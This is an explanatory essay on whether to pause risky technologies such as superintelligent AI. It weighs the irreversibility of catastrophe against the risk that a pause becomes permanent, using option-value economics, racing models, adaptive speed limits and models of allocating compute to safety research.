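# Pausing a Risky Technology: The Option to Proceed Later and the Danger of Lasting Stagnation

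## What is the argument for pausing a risky technology, and what is the reply?

Some technologies could do enormous and lasting harm soon after they are first used. Writers on catastrophic risk usually have in mind engineered viruses, self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent AI, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. One response is a *halt*, which here means any deliberate stop to the development or use of a technology, however long it is intended to last. Scientists can halt their own work voluntarily, a government can forbid it, or many governments can ban it by treaty. Whether a halt is wise depends partly on facts about the technology and partly on an older question in decision theory about how to choose when only some mistakes can be undone.

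### The two arguments

The case for halting starts from irreversibility:

1. Introducing the technology now might cause a catastrophe that ends humanity or ruins its prospects.
2. Nobody could undo such a catastrophe.
3. A society that halts can lift the halt later and go ahead, probably knowing more than it knows today.
4. Under uncertainty, a society should prefer a mistake it can correct to one it cannot.
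5. Therefore it should halt.

The reply grants that a failed introduction would be final. It disputes the claim that halting leaves a way back:

1. Some halts become permanent, including halts whose founders meant to lift them.
2. A civilization that never develops the technology may lose most of the good futures open to it.
3. If the halt is permanent, nobody can recover that loss either.
4. Therefore halting and proceeding both carry a chance of irreversible loss, and irreversibility alone cannot decide between them.

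If halting and proceeding can both lead to permanent losses, choosing between them requires judging how likely and how large each loss is. The argument for halting seemed to avoid these estimates because only proceeding looked irreversible. The reply gives no reason to proceed, and a supporter of halting can accept it while believing that few halts last forever, or that a stagnant world is far better than a dead one.

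The claim that a society can lift a halt depends on what "can" means. Legislators can repeal almost any law, but a treaty offers little real choice if no government dares to use its exit clause. *Option value* is the extra value a choice has because it leaves later choices open and one may learn something before making them. A family that rents in an unfamiliar town for a year before buying a house is paying for option value, but gets none if they learn nothing that year or if prices rise beyond what they can afford. A halt can likewise lose its option value if society learns nothing during it or can no longer lift it. *Entrenchment* is the process by which a halt meant to be temporary becomes hard or impossible to lift.

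### The basic terms

The *expected value* of a choice is the average worth of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $500 prize has an expected value of $5. By the same calculation, a one percent chance of a vast loss can outweigh a near-certain moderate gain, which is why small probabilities get so much attention in this debate.

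An *existential catastrophe* is an event that destroys humanity or permanently and drastically reduces its potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002). A virus that killed everyone would qualify, but a worldwide dark age from which people eventually recovered would not. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* describes the potential at stake as that for "desirable future development", so applying the definition requires some view of which futures are desirable.

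*Permanent stagnation* means that humanity survives but never reaches the level of technology that a very good future would need. For example, a world government might outlaw new technology, watch its citizens closely enough to stop every rebellion, and rule over healthy and fairly contented people until an asteroid kills the last of them. The ban would protect them from harmful inventions but keep their technology from ever advancing. Bostrom counts this as an existential catastrophe too, and the reply depends heavily on that classification. Such a regime would also be an example of *lock-in*, a state of institutions, values or power that can persist for an extremely long time without reversal.

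*Transition risk* is the one-off chance that introducing the technology causes an existential catastrophe. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still treats the test as an existential risk, because the probability that matters for a decision is the best estimate available at the time. *Background risk* is the yearly chance of existential catastrophe from other causes while the technology is absent. An asteroid strike, for example, is very unlikely in any given year, but the total risk grows the longer humanity stays exposed.

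The two often pull against each other. A large geoengineering project, one that deliberately alters the climate, might end the danger from climate change for good, or might cause a disaster of its own if engineers botched it. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses this case to show that waiting gives people time to find the flaws while the original danger continues. (Binder calls background risk "state risk", and some authors call transition risk "step risk".)

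A *pause* is a halt that is meant to end, and *relinquishment* is a halt that is meant to last or has come to be treated as lasting. An aviation regulator that grounds an airliner until engineers fix a fault has imposed a pause. A state that destroys its biological weapons and promises never to make more has relinquished them. Either halt may not go as intended, since the airliner's owners may scrap it before it flies again, and a new government may restart the weapons program.

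### Where the argument came from

The best-known modern call for relinquishment is the computer scientist Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in Wired in 2000. Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (the manipulation of matter at the atomic scale). Nuclear weapons require scarce materials and large installations, but Joy feared that knowledge alone might be enough to cause mass destruction with the newer technologies. Anyone can copy knowledge, and Joy wrote of dangerous ideas, "Once they are out, they are out." The products might also replicate themselves, so a single accident or attack could spread on its own.

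Joy considered other responses and rejected them. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the emigrants. A defensive shield, such as a nanotechnological immune system for the biosphere, might malfunction and attack the biosphere. He proposed relinquishment instead, which meant limiting the most dangerous technologies by giving up some lines of research entirely. His model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. These weapons would have been hard to create but easy to copy, so building them would eventually have armed the country's enemies. He conceded that inspection would be harder for technologies that companies develop for profit, and that it would reduce privacy and the protection of trade secrets.

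Joy named no end date and no conditions for resuming the work, so his case does not depend on the option to proceed later. He thought that some knowledge is best forgone altogether, and that neither greater wealth nor near-immortality justified the added risk of extinction. To answer him, a critic has to show that never proceeding would be a very great loss, not just that pauses tend to become permanent.

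Unlike Joy, Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that in a world of many independent states, it is probably impossible to suppress a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating machines could be fatal. He instead proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. He still left room for a pause with a condition for ending it. In his main nanotechnology scenario, governments restrict the use of the new machines, by force if necessary, until defenses against them exist.

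The same paper introduced *maxipok*, a rule of thumb for anyone acting on behalf of humanity as a whole: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", one without existential catastrophe. The rule can count for or against a halt. It gives no credit for reaching a good future early, so a century's delay doesn't matter by this measure if humanity still gets there, while every reduction in transition risk counts in full. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, first published in 2003, similarly concludes that standard utilitarians should care more about the safety of development than about its pace, even though it argues that each year of delay loses an enormous amount of value. But permanent stagnation is not an OK outcome in Bostrom's sense, so a halt that never ends fails the rule just as extinction does.

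The argument reached a much larger public in March 2023, when an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. About 30,000 people signed it, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That September, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, hosted a series of essays called *AI pause debate*. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) gave the reply its current form, warning that a moratorium meant to be temporary could become an indefinite ban. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander (2023) reported the other camp's observation that regulation usually prevents the bad things it targets, but prevents good things too. Readers who mainly fear extinction can take this as support for a pause, while for those who fear stagnation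 it is the main objection.

Demands have grown since then. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, under a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they still seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. If so, they are asking for a pause with no end date, which outsiders may find hard to distinguish from relinquishment.

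In his 2026 paper, Bostrom also criticizes a popular comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. A player who puts the revolver down is unharmed, but Bostrom thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation and will still have the disease after refusing it. He adopts a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist anyway, and on that view the disease in this analogy includes ordinary aging and death. One way he thinks a pause might go wrong is that a brief moratorium "calcifies into a de facto permaban". He still sees value in a short pause late in development, just before full deployment, so one can take the reply seriously without opposing every pause.

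In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026) argues that if opponents of restraint admit that in some realistic scenarios humanity survives only by slowing down, then their plan for those scenarios is to die. Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the case is especially strong for "building the brakes", or developing the ability to restrain AI development in case the evidence later calls for it. This applies option value to the halt itself, since a society without the means to stop cannot choose to stop later. He accepts that restraint delays benefits and can concentrate power in the hands of those who enforce it. He also accepts that it can create an *overhang*, in which unused inputs such as computing power pile up during a halt and allow a sudden jump when it ends.

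### Four quantities

Most of the disagreement among these writers comes down to four quantities. Three of them are matters of probability and have standard symbols.

| Question | Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| How far does waiting lower the risk? | p₀ | Transition risk now |
| | p₁ | Transition risk after a halt |
| | r | Yearly rate at which transition risk falls |
| What else can go wrong meanwhile? | h | Yearly background risk |
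| | s | Chance of catastrophe from other causes during the halt |
| Does the halt end? | q | Chance that nobody ever lifts the halt |
| How bad is it if it does not? | none | Worth of permanent stagnation, compared with extinction and with a very good future |

Waiting is useful to the extent that p₁ is lower than p₀. Sometimes thought alone can lower the estimate. Joy recounts that before the 1945 atomic test, a revised calculation cut the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. Other risks may be harder to reduce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, acknowledges that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short.

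The "other causes" behind s can include earlier versions of the halted technology. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models one-month pauses at different points during a period of rapid AI progress. A pause at the start lowers the total risk. Later pauses help less, and from about month 16 they increase it, because by then the AI already in use is dangerous and little future risk remains for new knowledge to prevent. In the model, shifting computing power into safety research during the pause makes learning more than twice as fast, but delays the point at which pauses become harmful by less than a month. The exact dates depend on the model's assumptions, but anyone who proposes a pause has to consider how much risk would continue during it.

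q is the probability that a halt becomes permanent, whatever its founders intend. The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, but a skeptic could still assign it a sizable q. Joy's relinquishment has a high q because it is meant to last. He could accept that because of his answer to the question in the last row, which is a dispute about value that no forecast can settle. People who believe that humanity could flourish indefinitely at roughly its present level of technology will tolerate a much higher q than people who share Bostrom's view of stagnation.

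A society can't set these quantities independently. A short halt keeps s small but may leave p₁ close to p₀. A longer halt gives researchers more time to reduce p₁, but it increases s and may also increase q if institutions and habits form around the ban.

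## When is it worth waiting before an irreversible step?

Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in relation to forests, factories and pollution. In their theory, waiting has option value when one of the available acts is irreversible, information about its consequences will arrive during the wait, and the decision-maker will be able and willing to act on that information. Someone who would go ahead regardless of the information, or hold back regardless, gains nothing from learning it.

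### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.9 and disastrous with probability 0.1. Introducing it now is worth 100 if it is good and minus 500 if it is disastrous, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. Never introducing it is worth zero. Introducing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40.

Now suppose that society can wait for a test that reveals which kind of technology it has. The delay lowers the value of a good technology from 100 to 90. Society goes ahead if the result is good and abandons the technology otherwise, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 0 = 81, about twice the value of going now. Waiting is better because it removes a one-in-ten chance of losing 500 and gives up only a tenth of the benefit.

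Real tests miss some bad cases. If this one catches only half of them, there is a 5% chance that a disastrous technology passes, and waiting is worth 81 − 0.05 × 500 = 56. If the wait reveals nothing, society takes the original gamble for a smaller prize, which is worth 31. The test has to catch more than 18% of the bad cases for waiting to be worth more than going now. False alarms also lower the value of waiting. If the test that misses half of the bad cases also rejects one good technology in five, waiting is worth 39.8, just below the value of going now.

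Waiting can also help if researchers use the time to make the technology safer. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the act will have become more beneficial. If engineers could repair every dangerous version, not just detect it, waiting would be worth 90, because society would always end up with a good technology. Whether engineers repair dangerous versions or only detect them, the transition risk falls from 10% (p₀) to zero (p₁), or to about 5% with the weaker test.

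### Quasi-option value

The idea of putting a figure on the value of waiting comes from two papers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied a planner who must decide whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it wild for now. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. In both analyses, planners take irreversible steps too often if they replace each uncertain benefit with its average and ignore information that will arrive later. This *irreversibility effect* holds even for a risk-neutral planner, one who cares only about expected value.

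Arrow and Fisher gave the name *quasi-option value* to the amount that such planners overlook. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calculate it as the value of waiting and learning minus the value of waiting without learning. In the example it is 81 − 31 = 50. If "go" and "stop" stand for the payoffs of the two choices open to society after the wait, and E means expected value, the general formula is:

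quasi-option value = E[max(go, stop)] − max(E[go], E[stop])

In the first term, the planner learns the truth and then picks the better option. In the second, the planner picks the option with the better average outcome before learning the truth. Learning the truth first can never lead to a worse outcome on average, so quasi-option value is never negative.

Going now can still be the right choice when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann were replying to the economist A. Myrick Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the overall advantage of waiting. In the example, that advantage is 81 − 40 = 41, which is the 50 gained by learning minus the 9 that delay would lose without any learning. If the chance of disaster were 1% instead, going now would be worth 94 and waiting for the full test only 89.1. Going now would then be better, even though quasi-option value would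 still be positive, at 5. Waiting becomes the better choice once the chance of disaster exceeds about 2%. Arrow and Fisher had made the same point in 1974, writing that irreversibility serves to "reduce the benefits, which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

They also proposed a notional tax on development, equal to the quasi-option value, to correct the decisions of planners who habitually ignore future information. Such a planner values going now at 40 and waiting at 31, and so goes ahead. A tax of 50 reduces the value of going now to −10, so the planner waits.

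Economists who study business investment arrived at a similar theory. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) treats the chance to build a factory like a stock option, which is the right, but not the obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) illustrates their approach with a firm that can build a widget factory now or wait one period to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. Building now gives up the chance to skip the factory if the price falls, and a conventional calculation leaves out that loss.

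Fisher argues that the two approaches are formally equivalent, but they can give different figures. In the worked example, the test is worth 50 to a society already committed to waiting. The right to wait is worth 41 to a society that could also proceed now, which is the figure Dixit and Pindyck's method gives. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) likewise distinguishes Arrow and Fisher's measure from the value of information in the decision as a whole. Fisher finds no disagreement between the two approaches on the conditions for waiting.

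### When the halt may not end

The calculation so far assumes that society can always proceed after good news. Let q again be the chance that nobody ever lifts the halt, and let a permanent halt be worth zero, the same as never introducing the technology. Waiting for the full test is then worth (1 − q) × 81. Going now is worth 40, so waiting is better only if q is below 1 − 40/81, or about 51%.

| Choice | Expected value if the halt always ends | q above which going now is better |
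|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 40 | |
| Wait and learn nothing | 31 | Going now is better at any q |
| Wait for a test that catches half of the bad cases | 56 | 29% |
| Wait for a test that catches every bad case | 81 | 51% |

If the test is poor, waiting is worthwhile only if the halt is less likely to become permanent. But a poor test probably makes a permanent halt more likely, because a technology that passes it still carries a risk of about 5%, which gives supporters a reason to keep the halt in place.

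Society can also fail in the opposite direction, by going ahead after a bad result. With the full test, waiting would still be better than going now unless society ignored bad results more than 82% of the time. But in this example, waiting would not be worthwhile if the chance of getting stuck were much higher than 50%.

If a permanent halt counts as zero, going ahead now is worse than never going ahead when the chance of disaster exceeds one in six, and no value of q can then make it better than waiting. The danger of entrenchment can therefore change the decision only for a technology that people would rather introduce today than never have. If a permanent halt would be worse than zero, for instance because society would remain exposed to other dangers, the limits on q are lower than the table shows.

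### Why the prospect of learning does not always favor caution

In the example, society either introduces the technology or does not, and the test result arrives with time. Under those assumptions, the prospect of learning can only strengthen the case for waiting, because it raises the value of waiting and leaves the value of proceeding now unchanged. Fisher and Hanemann accept that the prospect of learning favors some development if people can learn only by developing the technology. Many decisions are also about how much to do, such as how much of a new chemical to allow, and in those cases the prospect of learning can favor doing more now.

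In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general condition for whether the prospect of better information should lead society to use a risky technology less or more today. It depends on how one extra unit of use today would change later well-being, and how that change varies with what people come to believe about the danger. Better information spreads beliefs out, so that people who would otherwise have thought the danger moderate end up either alarmed or reassured. If a graph of the change against belief is concave, curving like an arch, this spreading lowers the average change and society should use less today. If the graph is convex, curving like a bowl, society should use more. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) restate the condition in *Scientific progress and irreversibility* and note its weakness, which is that one often cannot tell in advance which way the graph curves.

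In one model, a good may turn out to be toxic, and the damage depends on how much people consume over two periods. Two societies face the same risk and differ only in how much they will learn from science before the second period. The society that will learn more can expect to manage the danger more efficiently, so it is better off, worries less about the future, and has a reason to consume more today. But its future is also more variable, because it will respond strongly to whatever it learns, and this gives it a reason to consume less today.

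Gollier and colleagues prove that, for small risks and for risks with only two possible levels of damage, the reason to hold back outweighs the reason to proceed only if *prudence* is more than twice risk aversion. Prudence measures how much a person saves in response to an uncertain future. If v is the function that turns consumption into satisfaction, the condition is −v‴/v″ > 2 × (−v″/v′).

For the utility functions economists use most often, the condition holds only if relative risk aversion is below 1. (At exactly 1, doubling a person's consumption adds the same satisfaction however much the person had before.) Published estimates run from 0.1 to 100, so the condition may not hold. In simulations with a relative risk aversion of 0.5, Gollier and colleagues found that the prospect of better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 units to 4. When they added irreversibility,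 so that the toxic stock could shrink only through natural decay, consumption fell below 2. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the prospect of better information raised first-period consumption without irreversibility and had no consistent effect with it.

Economists disagree about how strongly the prospect of learning more justifies waiting. Gollier and Treich conclude in *Option Value and Precaution* that the case for precaution based on expected learning has "a weak economic basis". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize, although it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods. A laboratory study, *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996), found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect more information will choose a less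 irreversible position.

The difficult cases involve harm that builds up with use. The simpler result from the worked example still applies if the main danger comes from introducing the technology once, as with transition risk. When the choice is how far to restrict a technology already in use, expecting to know more later does not by itself show that people should restrict it more tightly today.

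### Irreversible damage and irreversible policy

Regulation can be irreversible too. Pindyck (2000), in *Irreversibilities and the timing of environmental policy*, points out that environmental rules impose *sunk costs*, which cannot be recovered. If a power company installs scrubbers and the pollution later proves harmless, the company can't get its money back. This is a reason to delay the rule. But the damage that a rule prevents may also be permanent, so preventing it is a "sunk benefit" and a reason to act early.

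Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, compares acting now with waiting in a numerical example. A policy that ends a source of pollution has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion and an expected benefit of $2.5 billion, which would justify adopting it at once under a conventional analysis. But in ten years society will learn whether each ton of pollution does 50% more damage than the current estimate or 50% less. Waiting, then adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is better by $87 million. If the pollution lasts longer, with only 1% decaying each year instead of 2%, acting now is better by $162 million.

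Greater uncertainty favors delay in this model. If the damage might be either zero or double the current estimate, with the same average as before, the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million. This is because society would have more reason to regret spending the $2 billion if the damage turned out to be zero. In a more elaborate version, where society can adopt the policy at any time, it should in some cases wait until the expected benefit is more than twice the cost.

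Pindyck then supposes that a later government can repeal the policy and recover part of what it cost. If the government can recover 90%, adopting the policy now is worth $98 million more than waiting. The break-even point is about 75%.

In Pindyck's model, a halt on a technology is a policy, and the catastrophe it might prevent corresponds to the most extreme form of environmental damage, because existential catastrophe never decays. The cost of the halt is mostly a stream of forgone benefits, which the model treats as recoverable to the extent that a government can end it. A halt that society can lift therefore resembles the policy with 90% of its cost recoverable, and the theory supports imposing it early. A halt that will become entrenched resembles the policy whose whole cost is sunk. In that case option value, first used to defend caution, also gives a reason to wait for better evidence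 before halting.

### How rivals destroy the option

All of this assumes that nobody else takes the step in the meantime. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies the extreme case, a race in which the winner takes nearly everything but a failure ruins all the competitors. The main example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the cognitive work humans can. Competitors can still choose to wait in some cases. Tan cites work by Helen Weeds in which two firms racing for a patent both hold back when uncertainty is high enough, but each firm risks only its own investment.

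In Tan's model, the player that deploys first pays an investment cost I. The technology is safe with probability π. If it is safe, the leader wins a prize V, and if it is not, each player loses D. When the follower gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D

The term containing D is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is larger than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the side that holds its fire survives, so the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason not to strike first.

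With the numbers from the worked example and no investment cost, leading is worth 40 and following is worth −50. If the loss from disaster, D, doubles to 1,000, leading is worth −10 and following −100. Even the leader now expects to lose from deployment, but each player would still rather lead than follow. Tan calls this the "suicide region". It grows with D, because a worse catastrophe raises the prize needed to justify deployment but not the prize needed to start a race. Deployment looks worse still when both players' losses are counted. Even with the original loss of 500 each, the leader's 40 and the follower's −50 add up to −10.

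Players who think they are unusually careful have a further reason to hurry. If a player believes that its own version is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, it expects to lose 100 instead of 50 by letting the rival go first. The larger the possible catastrophe, the more such a player wants to go first.

To restore the value of waiting, Tan proposes a private liability that falls only on the player who deploys an unsafe system. The liability has to reach 2D, because the leader otherwise ignores the loss to the follower. In the example, 2D is 1,000, which lowers the value of leading to −60 and makes following, at −50, the better choice. (The formula in an earlier draft, *The Suicide Region*, required no liability when the winner takes everything, even though the pressure to deploy is strongest then.) Another remedy is to share the prize. If the follower received half, going first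 would bring no advantage.

Tan acknowledges that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but expects smaller sums to help, especially against disasters that society would survive. Since no court could collect after an existential catastrophe, the deployer would post the money in advance and lose it for deploying without a safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. This design should need far less money than the formula implies, because under the formula the leader pays only when the technology fails, which in the example happens one time in ten. A penalty of 100 on every uncertified deployment would have the same effect as a charge of 1,000 on failure.

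The model's larger problem is that it compares only leading with following, so it assumes that somebody will deploy. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait to future research. Once there is some chance that the rival will also hold back, the loss from disaster, D, no longer cancels out. Suppose one player waits for the full test, and following is worth −50 if the rival deploys in the meantime. Waiting is then better than going now if the chance of being overtaken is below 31%, or below 15% with the weaker test. If D is 1,000, the limit for the full test rises from 31% to 50%. A worse disaster therefore does encourage waiting, if one player's restraint has some chance of preventing it.

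This makes beliefs about the rival crucial. In a RAND report that Tan discusses, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find that before a race has begun, mutual restraint can be stable if the cost of failure exceeds the advantage of being first. Reliable monitoring could extend that restraint by letting each side see that the other is far from deployment. Tan warns that monitoring could also cause a sprint near the end, when the player that is behind sees that it is about to lose.

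Because the risks are so uncertain, Tan would rather have incentives favor delay too much than too little, arguing that the losses from delay are "recoverable and finite". That description fits the 10 units of benefit that society gives up in the worked example by waiting for the test, but not the loss if the test shows the technology is good and nobody lifts the halt.

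## Does the missing knowledge come from waiting or from going ahead?

In the worked example, the test result arrived with time. Some knowledge comes that way, because researchers can study a technology's dangers, argue about them and design better tests while nobody uses it. Other knowledge comes only from use. Even after years of laboratory work, a side effect that strikes one patient in ten thousand can go unnoticed until many thousands of people have taken the drug. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, call these two kinds of learning *learning by waiting* and *learning by doing*. Learning by waiting delays whatever benefits the technology has, while learning by doing risks expanding the use of a dangerous technology that nobody can later withdraw.

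A halt has option value only to the extent that society learns from waiting. If society can find out which kind of technology it has only by using it, a complete halt in the example is worth at most 31, compared with 40 for going ahead at once, and extending the halt doesn't help.

Suppose instead that society introduces the technology at a tenth of full scale and learns from this trial whether it is good or disastrous. A good technology yields 10 during the trial and 81 from the delayed remainder. A disastrous one loses 50, a tenth of the full loss. The trial is then worth 0.9 × 91 − 0.1 × 50 = 76.9, almost as much as the 81 from waiting for the perfect test.

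This assumes that a trial at a tenth of the scale does a tenth of the damage, but an engineered virus that escapes from a small laboratory can still spread everywhere. If a trial of a disastrous technology caused the whole disaster, the trial would be worth 31.9, less than going ahead at once. Small trials are therefore a good substitute for a halt when harm grows with use, but not when the first use could cause the full harm.

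### Limiting speed instead of stopping

Koh and Sanguanmoo, two economists at MIT, ask how a regulator should act when both kinds of learning are possible. In their model, a firm develops a technology that is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. At each date the firm can scale the technology up or hold it steady, but can never scale it down. Scaling up increases the benefit to society if the technology is beneficial and the harm if it is harmful. The firm favors more scaling than is best for society, either because it does not bear the full harm or because it captures an outsized share of the gains.

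Scaling up a technology reveals more about it, and so does the passage of time. The two can interact, since some side effects become visible only after a technology has been in wide use for a while. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell what the firm will learn, how quickly, or exactly how eager it is to go ahead.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on the technology's level that can rise over time, rather than a tax, a permanent cap or a mixture of the two. The cap at each date is how far the regulator would scale the technology if it were running the project itself with only its own information. The firm pays nothing for staying at or below the cap and may not exceed it. The cap rises sooner if the evidence is reassuring and stays where it is if the evidence is alarming.

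This policy is *robustly optimal*, which means that its worst case is at least as good as the worst case of any other policy. The worst case is the combination of private knowledge and preferences on the firm's side that would turn out most badly for society. The proof has two parts:

1. No policy can guarantee society more than the regulator could achieve by running the project itself, because the firm might know nothing extra.
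2. The speed limit never delivers less than that. The firm is the more eager party, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it must have learned something, or expect to learn something, that makes holding back better for society too.

The speed limit is also *time-consistent*, meaning the regulator never has a reason to abandon it. Whatever has happened so far, no other way of continuing would be at least as good for society in every case and better in some. Other policies can fail this test. For example, if a tax schedule makes it cheaper for the firm to continue as it approaches the cap, the regulator will later want to remove that incentive. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both time-consistent and robust to the firm's knowledge and preferences.

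A pause is a speed limit of zero, which is the right limit whenever the regulator would not proceed if it ran the project itself. This result counts against deciding in advance either to ban development or to leave it unrestricted. A fixed ban gives up learning by doing and ignores whatever people learn by waiting, while unrestricted development leaves the decision to the party that is too eager to proceed. But the regulator in the model always raises the limit when the evidence supports it. Real regulators may be too frightened to do so, or may benefit from the ban, and time-consistency in this sense does not protect against either problem.

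A technology can also become safer over time, as when researchers develop a vaccine or legislators pass new rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by assuming that a harmful technology becomes beneficial at some rate, which may be slower at larger scales. In their model, the best policy is still an adaptive speed limit, but the regulator has to recalculate the cap.

The idea grew out of a simpler model in *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), which assumed that the firm learns only by doing. The best policy in that model combines a one-off fee with a hard quota on development, with no further charge below the quota. Koh and Sanguanmoo compare it to a "regulatory sandbox", in which firms can try out new products without immediately facing all the usual rules. If the regulator learns too, it should adjust the quota as its beliefs change. They stress that robustness does not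 require holding up progress forever, which "would be a different kind of tragedy".

The quota protects against "weak optimism", in which a firm stays just hopeful enough to continue even though a regulator with the same beliefs would stop. This can easily happen when harm is rare and extreme, because each month without a disaster makes the firm slightly more confident. Under a simple tax on development, society's worst-case losses have no limit.

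In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause now seems premature, because more powerful AI systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. Some of this learning by doing would probably not have happened during a halt. But the argument in their earlier paper implies that the absence of disaster is weak evidence about the rare, extreme harms that matter most for transition risk.

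Slowing down can increase the danger if the extra time doesn't produce useful safety knowledge. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* considers a rule that cuts the share of computing power going to AI capability research from 50% to 7.7%, which lengthens a period of rapid progress from 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous systems are in use for longer at every stage.

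### Learning first or learning later

Even when waiting does produce knowledge, it may produce more at some stages than at others. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* works out when a pause for safety research should begin. Its model follows a laboratory from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The laboratory divides its growing computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Running the current system and advancing to a stronger one are both dangerous, and safety knowledge reduces both dangers in the same proportion.

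The value of a short pause, per month, is approximately

mA − w

where m is the proportion by which a month of research reduces all later danger, A is the total danger still ahead, and w is the danger of running the current system for a month. (A total danger of A corresponds to a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−A.) At the start of the main scenario A is 1.386, which corresponds to 75%. A month of research at the usual rate removes about 8% of later danger, and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause reduces the total danger by 0.117. Later on, A shrinks and w grows.

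If m is constant, this favors pausing early, because early knowledge protects more of what follows. But m may rise if stronger systems make safety research more productive, and methods developed for weak systems may not work on strong ones. Delaying a pause from one date to another reduces the total danger only if the extra protection after the later date outweighs two losses:

- the protection forgone between the two dates
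- any increase in the danger of standing still

The table shows the results of a 12-month pause in which the laboratory moves its computing power from capability work to safety research. Without a pause, the probability of catastrophe is 75% in every row.

| Productivity of safety research | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk if it starts in the best month |
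|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Triples | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Constant | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Triples | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Starting the pause much later lowers the risk only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge also loses value. Even then, the risk is only about three percentage points lower than with an immediate pause.

In the main scenario, a regulator also promises to cap the danger in any month at about 1.6% for each of three companies, and to let no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival cannot overtake. Without any safety knowledge, running the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so research has to halve the danger nearly six times. Each halving takes at least 2.9 months even if all computing power goes to safety, so the research needs at least about 17 months,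 and development can last 30 months at most. The regulator therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes.

Under a plan called "learn-then-replay", the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone and then repeats its original path of development. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path that once needed half of the computing power needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety research. The plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The probability of catastrophe is 8% at that level and 2% at the assumed value. Customers receive nothing until development ends and lose 13% of the value of their services over five years.

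The 75% risk, the 18 months and the benefit of extra time all come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

### Choosing before anyone knows how productive safety research is

Without that measurement, a regulator cannot responsibly promise a ceiling, but it may still be able to choose a sensible policy. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, uses the same model to study a regulator that must fix the shares of computing power in advance. Customers may lose up to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period at full speed.

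If the regulator knows how safety research works, raising that research's share of computing power from 5% to about 15% throughout lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Spending the same budget mostly at the beginning, when safety research gets more than a third of the computing power, lowers it to 51%. Learning early is better here even though development never stops.

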